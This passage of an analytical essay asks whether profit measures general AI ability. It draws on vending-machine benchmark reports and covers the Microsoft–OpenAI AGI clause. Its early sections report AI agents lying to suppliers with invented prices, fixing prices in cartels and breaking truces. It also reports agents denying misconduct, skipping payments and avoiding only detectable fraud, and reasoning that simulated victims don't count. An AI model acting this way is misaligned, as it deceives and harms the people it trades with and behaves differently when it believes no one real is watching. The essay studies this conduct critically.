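Lying to suppliers can be worth much more. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. The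 lie would save up to $700 on 2,000 sodas.

Fixing prices with rivals raises profit without any improvement in buying or stocking. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with two rivals and then raised its own prices for core drinks by about 34%. If a can cost $1 and had sold for $2, that increase would raise the price to $2.68 and the profit per can from $1.00 to $1.68, as long as customers kept buying. Opus 4.8 also threatened rivals with a price war if they went below the agreed prices.

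Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs's other, internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If those 13 cartels had fallen at random among the 24 runs, Fable 5 would have had at least nine of them about one time in 20, so the difference is probably real, though the sample is small. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of all its emails that discussed coordination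 was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Deceiving a rival is dishonest, but if the agreement was to keep prices high, customers gained when Opus 5 broke it. The number of broken agreements is therefore a better measure of how far other agents can trust a model than of harm to the public.

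Press reports have mixed up two sets of results for Opus 5. TechRepublic writes that it reached a record average balance of $11,182 in "competitive" operation while inventing bids and breaking agreements with rivals. The $11,182 comes from Vending-Bench 2, a solo test with no rivals, so price-fixing and broken truces cannot have contributed to the record. That misconduct happened in the Arena, where Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. Invented quotes could have contributed to the record, since a model can lie to suppliers in either setting.

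### Did the cheats earn more?

If cheating were the main route to high profits, the models that cheated most should have finished on top. The record is mixed.

| Model | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Cartel, lies to suppliers and customers | Highest solo balance when released |
| GPT-5.5 | Honest quotes, refused to collude | Beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena |
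| Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing only | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
| Fable 5 | Started cartels, invented a rival quote | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| Opus 5 | Cartels, invented quotes, ignored refunds, 11 broken truces | Lost to GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena |
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | Highest solo balance as of September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | Second-highest solo balance; won three of four Arena games |

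GPT-5.5 is the best counterexample to the idea that profit rewards cheating. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics and that Opus 4.7 had lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in the result, but he was citing Andon Labs, whose later posts also say that GPT-5.5 did well without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra then earned more alone than any earlier model, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

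These comparisons show that an agent can win honestly, but they can't show whether cheating helps, because the models differ in skill as well as conduct. GPT-5.5 may have won because it bought and priced better, and it might have won by more if it had colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times in the Arena. It also earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, but its refusal to collude can't explain that difference, because a solo model has no rivals to collude with. The cleanest comparison would be to have one model play the same games twice, once with the suppliers checking every claimed quote and once without.

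GPT-6 Sol's behavior suggests that the honest record of OpenAI's models may not last. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer who looked only at balances would see a large improvement but not the lying.

### "Whatever it takes"

Some of the misconduct may come from the instructions. Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after one year, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the newspaper BusinessDay. The system prompt on the Andon Labs page for Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". An agent that took these words literally could conclude that its employer wanted it to lie.

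A manager who told an employee to do whatever it takes would not expect her to defraud suppliers, and a generally capable agent should understand that too. The instructions also can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. Changing them may still help. TechRepublic mentions the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. In the Arena, agents could email the management about problems, but every email got the same automatic reply and no one intervened.

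Many of the agents also seem to have known that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 once decided that it could message rivals about prices because "the sim" allowed it. Another time it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks this restraint came from fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed to fix prices as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

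This conduct can be seen as harmless, since the cheated customers are simulated. On this view, how a model behaves in the Arena is weak evidence of how it would treat real people, just as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar in the rest of her life. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has established that AI models can tell a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from life.

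The Bottleneck Labs trials support Petersson's caution, because their agents sent spam and unrequested invoices to real people. But those agents were different models working under a deadline, so the trials don't show what Opus 5 would do in a real shop. By contrast, five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic's and Andon Labs' findings can both be correct if a model's honesty depends on how much it stands to gain by lying.

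An agent's awareness that it is in a simulation also makes its simulated profit a less reliable guide to what it would earn in the real world. If it cheats only because it believes the customers are fake, its simulated profit overstates what it would earn from customers it believed were real. If it behaves well only because it expects to be punished in the simulation, it may behave worse and earn more outside it.

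### Optimizing models to win customers

The discussion so far has covered models that are told to make money. A developer could also train models on how much they make, which puts much more pressure on profit as a measure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models for success with simulated audiences in three settings and measured both their success and their honesty.

| Setting | Competitive gain | What rose alongside it |
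|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Deception rose even though El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful and grounded. Training that rewards something else can therefore override an instruction to be honest. A ranking by sales would have put the optimized models 6.3% ahead without showing that they had become less honest.

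These are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting point. If 10 of every 100 advertisements had been deceptive before the training, a 14.0% rise would raise that number to about 11.4. It is also unclear how much the added deception contributed to the gain in sales, since some of the gain may reflect better product descriptions, with the false claims as a side effect. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers who catch a seller lying can warn others.

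The results still matter for the proxy because a profit test would soon stop being a neutral measurement. Once customers and investors treated profit as the sign of general intelligence, developers would have a strong incentive to train for it. Vending-Bench balances would then rise both through better shopkeeping and for the reason El and Zou describe, and it would be hard to tell the two apart.

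### Is fraud evidence of ability?

Crude fraud produces false positives because it takes very little ability. An agent can send spam or unrequested invoices, or ignore refund requests, without any skill at running a business. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, about one of the 90 narrow systems made money, and a profitable system had about an 85% chance of being general. If fraud let four more narrow systems make a profit, that chance would fall to about 50%.

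Skilled fraud is different. Opus 5.5 once sent a new supplier a list of more than a dozen prices it falsely claimed to have paid, each about 0.79 times the true figure. They were low enough to win a discount but close enough to the real prices to look plausible. It attributed them to a distributor that it said had just closed, so the supplier could hardly check. It also claimed months of business with that distributor when the relationship had lasted about three weeks. A person who did this would need to understand what the other side knows, will believe and can verify, and these abilities are also useful in honest work.

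Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a system that earned high rewards through deception in a wide range of environments would have high universal intelligence. Chollet would ask whether the agent had to invent a new deception for a new situation or was repeating one from its training. By either standard, successful fraud can be good evidence of ability, but only if the victims are alert. The victims in Vending-Bench 2 are language models, and the supplier that matched an invented price of $1.00 seems not to have asked for proof, while a real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice.

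A defender of the proxy can accept that a profit came from skilled fraud and still count it as a sign of general ability, but she can't defend making that profit the target of training. A developer who trained agents to pass Suleyman's $100,000 test would be training them to commit fraud whenever fraud was the easiest way to pass. The better the test measured this kind of ability, the more dangerous the agents that passed it would be.

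Rewarding fraud also produces false negatives, because a capable agent that refuses to cheat may rank below a less capable one that does. If suppliers believe invented quotes, an honest agent has to do better elsewhere to match the profit of an agent that invents them.

### Leaving out unlawful gains

One remedy is to exclude unlawful profit, much as a court can order a fraudster to hand back the proceeds. Someone then has to find the unlawful acts, decide which ones count, and work out how much profit they produced.

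Finding instances of cheating takes a lot of work. A single Vending-Bench 2 run lasts 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, even 60 million tokens is 45 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. An auditor could read only the emails to customers, suppliers and rivals, but she would miss the information the model had when it wrote them, so she couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. In practice the auditor would probably be another AI system, which would make errors of its own.

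The agents may also avoid the acts that an auditor would notice. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation, but suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily others could detect an act and little on how much harm it would cause. If so, subtracting the profit from frauds an auditor finds would leave the profit from subtler frauds in the total and reward the models that hide fraud best.

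Estimating how much an agent gained by fraud requires a guess about what would have happened without it. When Opus 5.5 got its sodas for $1.00 by lying, the price it could have got honestly was somewhere between $1.00 and the $1.35 it had been paying, so its unlawful gain on 2,000 sodas was between nothing and $700. The tester could avoid the guess by disqualifying any run that contained an unlawful act, but then a generally honest agent would usually fail a long run. An agent with a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a false claim in each message would get through 4,000 messages without one only about 14% of the time.

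The law itself has grey areas. Competing shops that watch one another's prices and never undercut them can end up charging as much as a cartel, and American law generally allows this if they haven't agreed to it. Opus 4.8 called its own conduct "tacit" coordination, but it had exchanged messages with its rivals, which looks much more like an agreement. Opus 5 offered rivals a bulk discount if they followed its retail prices, and the legality of such terms varies by country. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy into its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers who had sent goods twice by mistake. An auditor would also have to decide how to treat innocent mistakes, such as the illegal onion contract that Claudius nearly agreed to.

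Testers can instead leave the profit as it is and report conduct separately. Andon Labs did this with its real vending machines in 2025, when it monitored agents' performance and misbehavior as two categories. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) makes the same separation in EconSafeBench, a benchmark that checks whether agents obey constraints while pursuing an economic goal. It distinguishes economic capability from economic safety, which it defines as the ability to pursue the goal without violating rules on regulation, information, fairness or the use of data. A portfolio agent that doubled its clients' money by trading on confidential news would be capable but unsafe, as would a hiring agent that cut costs by setting unfair wages.

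With two scores, nobody has to calculate the exact value of each lie, and a developer gains less by training its model to cheat. But the profit score still includes money made by cheating. Opus 5's entry for the Arena would show about $7,000 and a cartel in every game. To judge how well it ran its shop, readers would have to guess how much it could have earned without the cartels.

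## Do the earnings of AI companies show how general their systems are?

An AI company's profit depends on even more things besides its systems' ability than an agent's bank balance does. These include the company's prices, sales staff, data centre costs and competitors. The developer-earnings claim is that profit can still measure how general the company's AI is. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a version of this claim into a contract, and for several years large sums depended on it.

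### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to sell its technology until OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs something more concrete than the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the problem with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and other disasters. Vague terms in early bonds led to long lawsuits, so the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular place.

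In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given its investors. According to the passage that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

The $100 billion figure came from the cap OpenAI set on investors' earnings when it created its for-profit arm in 2019. GeekWire, a technology news site, found an email from that year in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If the investors had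 negotiated a cap half as high, the same AI system would presumably have counted as AGI at $50 billion.

### Earned, or able to earn?

The companies never published the agreement, and accounts of it differ. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, a model would count as AGI as soon as it generates at least $100 billion in profit. The Decoder writes that the systems need to generate that much in returns for early investors. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumes that the sum is OpenAI's own profit in a single year, though its writer admits that he could not read the original article. All these accounts go back to The Information's report, so the passage Willison quotes from it is the best guide. That passage refers to a total owed to investors, not a yearly profit, and to systems that are able to generate that total.

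If the test required OpenAI to earn the $100 billion first, accountants could check whether it had. If the ability to earn that much was enough, the test would judge potential rather than deployment, as Morris and colleagues recommend. But a company's accounts don't show that ability, so someone would have to forecast what the system would earn over many years, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the forecast.

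The Decoder also reports that the agreement kept the older requirement, that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and added the profit condition to it. If so, $100 billion in profit from a chatbot that only sold advertising would not have been enough. On this reading, the profit condition was mainly meant to ensure that investors got their return before Microsoft lost access to the technology, and it is weak evidence of what either company thought intelligence was.

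### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later they removed AGI from the terms (Microsoft, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
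|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it, the panel verifies it | No longer affects the contract |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Last through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Last through 2032, not exclusive |

The panel's decision would have affected a great deal of money, because a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Reuters puts at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Nobody published the panel's criteria or members, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. But according to GeekWire, the restructuring of the previous autumn had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the definition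 still referred to the maximum profits owed to early investors, it is unclear what sum that now was.

Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the agreement also ended the panel and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

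The end of the clause is only weak evidence against using profit as a proxy. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the new talks was that OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through Amazon. OpenAI never made a profit while the clause was in force, so the profit threshold was never used to tell a general system from a narrow one.

### Large profits from other things, and good models that earn little

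Several companies have made about $100 billion in profit in a year without anything close to general AI. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made roughly $106 billion in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion that year, mostly from advertising, and Apple made about $94 billion in its 2024 financial year, with the iPhone as its largest product.

A defender could answer that the clause concerned profits from AI systems. That rules out oil and phones, but it does not so easily rule out advertising. Google uses machine learning to predict which advertisement a person will click, and chooses what to show partly on that basis. Such a program is narrow, yet it helps to earn tens of billions of dollars a year, in large part because billions of people already use Google's search engine.

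Profit can also understate how general a company's systems are. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, is very profitable, but its trading programs cannot hold a conversation. Ranking the two companies by profit would put Virtu far ahead of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

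Some developers charge little for their best models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench 2. Z.ai has released the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of its models, so anyone with suitable hardware can use those models' full ability without adding to Z.ai's profit.

An AI company's profit also depends on how much it spends on its next model. Suppose a company takes in $40 billion a year from a model that costs $15 billion to run, and spends $50 billion developing a successor. It loses $25 billion. If it stopped developing the successor, it would make $25 billion a year from the same model for as long as customers stayed.

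### Revenue has risen with capability

Revenue is a better candidate than profit, because it leaves out what a company spends on the future. OpenAI's has grown enormously.

| Period | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.1 billion (target) | |
| 2024 | About $4 billion (forecast) | About $5 billion (forecast) |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion |

The 2022 target comes from notes by Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, which GeekWire found in court filings. The 2024 forecasts come from Thurrott and heise online. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would take in $40 billion a year, ten times the 2024 forecast. Its models improved greatly over the same period. An observer could have guessed this from its revenue but not from its profit, because its loss grew almost ninefold, from $5 billion to an annual pace of about $44 billion.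 The two loss figures may follow different accounting rules, but that could hardly explain so large an increase.

None of the figures in the table is audited. OpenAI gave the 2026 figures to investors privately, and anonymous sources passed them to the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on them. Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the same quarter, and PYMNTS gives its operating loss as $567 million. Anthropic disclosed its results as it prepared to sell shares to the public, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited even then. Bloomberg warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. For example, if a cloud provider sells $100 of a developer's AI and keeps $20, one developer might record $100 in revenue and another $80.

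Annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, is even less reliable. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting treatment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put a number on the link between capability and revenue. It estimates that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many benchmarks. If R is revenue and E is the score, then

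$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/15}$$

so a gain of 5 points would slightly more than double revenue. Revenue that tracks a broad index is the kind of agreement that Chollet recommended looking for. The link also makes sense, since customers will pay an AI to do more kinds of work as it gets better at them. The Information attributes OpenAI's third-quarter rebound to demand for its newer models and business products (in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

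But revenue and capability have both risen almost continuously, and any two quantities that rise over the same years will appear closely linked. The number of data centres would also track the index. A stricter test is whether revenue and capability speed up and slow down together. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third. If the estimate held exactly for a single company, Anthropic's models would have gained about 6 points in the second quarter and only 2.5 in the third. The uneven revenue growth more likely reflects how quickly customers signed up, and how hard OpenAI was competing for them, than a sudden slowdown in research.

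The same difficulty arises when comparing companies. Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in the third quarter, which on the AI Futures estimate would correspond to a lead of about 3.5 points. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes Anthropic's higher sales partly to the popularity of its Claude coding tool. Coding is only one kind of work, and a system that excelled at it but could do nothing else might earn its developer billions and still be narrow.

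### Price, computing supply and competition

OpenAI's early experience with ChatGPT shows how much revenue can change for reasons other than the generality of a system. According to one court filing, Altman described the chatbot, released in November 2022, as a "research preview" built on existing technology. It reached 100 million users within two months. Demand rose far more than the model's ability had, because the chat window made an existing kind of model much easier to use.

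OpenAI then ran out of computing power. In early 2023 Altman told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that ChatGPT was at its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Legal issues had delayed plans to charge for it. If one in 20 of those people had paid the eventual price of $20 a month, OpenAI would have matched its revenue target for all of 2022 in two months, at $50 million a month. With more chips, the same model would have earned far more.

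Price matters as much to earnings. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so over a billion people use it each week for free. OpenAI could raise its revenue by moving some of them to a paid plan or showing them more advertisements, without improving the model. Offering a better deal can also lower revenue. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, so a customer who switched from either one would have to use twice as much to bring in the same revenue.

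EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra during those two months. Two months may be too short for new models to affect sales, but someone looking only at the accounts would have concluded that OpenAI's systems had not improved.

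Competition makes a company's revenue depend on how its models compare with its rivals'. Bloomberg describes OpenAI regaining momentum through new models and aggressive price cuts while Anthropic's growth slowed. Similarly, the Swedish trading firms' income depended on their speed relative to one another. If every AI company's models became twice as useful overnight, each company might keep about the same share of customers and have to pass most of the gain on to them through lower prices.

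### Would a truly general system already earn far more?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in 2025 that AI companies' modest revenue shows that their systems still lack something important. Knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in $108 billion a year, or about half of one percent of knowledge workers' earnings if those total $20 trillion. On the AI Futures estimate, closing the gap between revenue and those earnings would take about 34 more points on the index, though nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far beyond the data.

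Patel thinks companies hold back on adopting AI because it is still hard to get humanlike work out of the models, mainly since they do not learn on the job as employees do. An employee who gets a client's name wrong once will usually get it right later, but a model may need a reminder every time. Patel rejects the explanation that companies are just slow to adopt new technology, since they hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and they may choose badly. An AI that could work like a person would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could hire a thousand more.

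In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption lags well behind capability. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy, which is limited by how fast people and institutions change. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

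Their position doesn't imply that current AI is general. They also point out that tests can overstate how well a system works in practice. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Poor sales of such a tool would accurately reflect its limited ability. But their argument about slow adoption weakens Patel's inference, because even an excellent tool might sell slowly.

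Patel's argument is more convincing for work that an AI could take over without the job being changed first. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI with the abilities of a good employee could fit into an existing job and help reorganize the work around it. Anthropic's revenue also more than tripled in two quarters, so customers can adopt AI very quickly when it does something they want. But software companies, which buy much of this AI, are unusually well prepared for it because their work is already on computers and they can automatically test the code a model writes. Narayanan and Kapoor's account better fits hospitals and courts, where mistakes are dangerous and the law may require a human to sign off.

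Low revenue also doesn't show how much work AI is doing, because revenue is the amount of work multiplied by its price. In the earlier example, competition cut the price of a $100 translation to about 50 cents. If AI did all $20 trillion of knowledge work at that rate, its developers would take in $100 billion a year, slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic do now. AI hasn't taken over all that work, because hundreds of millions of people still do it for a living. The evidence for Patel's conclusion therefore comes at least as much from employers still paying people as from AI companies' accounts.

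### Nadella's growth measure

On Patel's podcast in February 2025, Nadella dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. At its normal growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles in roughly 23 years, while at 10% it would double in just over seven.

His measure would count benefits that never reach an AI company. If the price of a translation falls from $100 to 50 cents, the customer can spend the other $99.50 on something else. Economic statistics adjust for falling prices, though imperfectly, but they would still miss most of the benefit to the billion people who use ChatGPT for free.

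World economic growth of 10% would be hard to explain without some extraordinary new technology, so it would be strong evidence that AI had changed the economy. It would be weaker evidence that any one system was general, since many narrow systems for designing drugs, running factories and driving lorries might together have the same effect. Failure to reach 10% would be even weaker evidence against generality than a developer's low revenue, because growth also has to wait for changes in buildings, power stations, laws and customers' habits.

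Nadella's measure also suited Microsoft. When he proposed it, Microsoft still stood to lose some of its rights if OpenAI declared AGI, so it benefited from a standard that was very hard to meet. OpenAI stood to gain from an easier one. Reuters reported that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. By Nadella's standard, a system with so little effect would not count as AGI.

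## What would make a profit test informative

A tester who sets up a business for an AI to run can control many of the things that make a company's accounts hard to interpret. She can also estimate beforehand how informative a profit would be.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable that result is if the system is generally intelligent than if it is not:

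$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not general})}$$

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds of the belief by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

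In a hypothetical example, a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is general, or odds of 1 to 9. She expects 50% of general systems and 10% of other systems to make a profit, so the likelihood ratio of a profit is 5. A profit would raise the odds to 5 to 9, a chance of about 36%. Failure to make a profit has a probability of 50% for a general system and 90% for any other, a likelihood ratio of 0.56, so it would lower her estimate only to about 6%.

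Now suppose she requires a profit in three unrelated businesses, and 30% of general systems and 0.2% of others would manage it. The ratio is 150, and success raises her belief that the system is general to about 94%. Both success rates are higher than the 12.5% and 0.1% she would get by multiplying the single-business chances. This is because a general system that runs one shop well will often run the next one well too, and a few other systems will have a trick, such as sending false invoices, that works in almost any business.

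The likelihood ratio describes the test, but the final belief also depends on where the tester started:

| Belief beforehand | After one profit | After one failure | After profits in three unrelated businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10% | 36% | 6% | 94% |
| 50% | 83% | 36% | 99% |

A harder test makes failure less informative. By these numbers, 70% of general systems would fail a test that requires profit in all three businesses, so failing would lower a 10% belief that a system is general only to about 7%.

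### Unfamiliar businesses

The ratio of 150 depends on the businesses being unrelated. Suppose the tester picks three vending machines in different parts of one city. A program that can only run vending machines, and makes money from one, will probably make money from all three. Perhaps 9% of the non-general systems and 45% of the general ones would pass. The ratio would again be 5, so three profits would be no better evidence of generality than one. She would learn far more from a vending machine, a translation service and a secondhand bicycle shop.

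She also has to keep the businesses secret until the test starts, or a developer could train its model on simulations of them. Some benchmark designers already take similar precautions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 240 freelance projects, 230 of which are kept private. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, helped build that test and lists a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the questions.

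Because the test businesses must stay secret, each set can be used only once. If a newer model earns more in a new set, it may be more able or the businesses may be easier. The tester can find out by running the old model on the new set too, which doubles the computing bill.

### Repeated runs

At fair odds, one gambler in ten can multiply a stake tenfold, so a system can too easily pass a single run by luck. Suppose the 10% of non-general systems that profit do so by chance, and the tester requires a profit in at least three runs out of five. A non-general system, with a 10% chance of profit in each run, would pass 0.9% of the time, while a general system with a 50% chance in each run would pass half the time. General systems would then be about 58 times as likely to pass as non-general ones, up from 5 times with a single run, and a pass would raise a 10% belief that a system is general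 to 87%.

Repeating the test would not expose a trick that works every time. If 10% of non-general systems had such a trick, they would still pass, and the ratio would stay at 5 or lower.

Repeating a task reveals unreliability. According to TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new Refactoring Leaderboard*, Scale Labs found that models given three attempts at a coding task were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once as to succeed every time. A developer that counted any success in three attempts would make its model look much more dependable than it is.

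Running each of three businesses five times would cost about $30,000 per model if each run cost as much as a KellyBench run with GPT-5.4, roughly $2,000. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper way to predict agents' scores on four benchmarks of coding and research tasks. It used at most a few hundred short questions chosen from existing tests, and predicted 14 models' scores to within 4 percentage points on average for less than 1% of the cost. None of the four benchmarks involved earning money. If short questions predicted profit that well, that would be good evidence that profit tracks other abilities, but there would be little reason to run the businesses.

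### Controls

A profit test should also run the same business with two baselines, an idle agent and a narrow program. Comparison with the idle agent shows whether acting was worthwhile, and an idle agent would have beaten most agents in the real-money trials. Comparison with the narrow program shows whether the business requires general ability. In Bazaar, the pricing simulation, a simple statistical method made money, so making a profit there is little evidence of general ability. If the narrow program makes money, the tester can discard the business or count only how much more the tested system earns than the program.

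Testing narrow programs also lets her estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is otherwise a guess. But she could not measure a rate as low as 0.2% directly, because she would have to see about 1,500 narrow programs attempt all three businesses without a single success to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. In practice she would measure the rate in each business separately and combine the rates by assuming the businesses are unrelated.

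It is hard to write a good narrow program for a business that nobody knew about until last week, and a careless one makes the agent look clever by comparison. The tester could offer programmers a prize for the most profitable entry, but this would delay the test while they work.

### A human comparison

The top of the ratio can be estimated from people, because their general intelligence is not in doubt. If ten of 20 people make a profit with the same stake and access as the agent, 50% is a reasonable estimate of how often a generally intelligent system would, although with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If none of the 20 makes a profit, the agent's failure to make one is no evidence against its general intelligence.

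The tester can use the human results to choose a business in which failure would be evidence against general intelligence. Suppose 90% of people and 10% of narrow programs profit, and a generally intelligent system would profit as often as people do. If the tester starts with a 10% belief that a system is generally intelligent, a failure lowers it to about 1% and a profit raises it to 50%. But a business that 90% of people can run at a profit will often suit a simple program too. If 40% of narrow programs profit, a profit raises the belief only to 20%.

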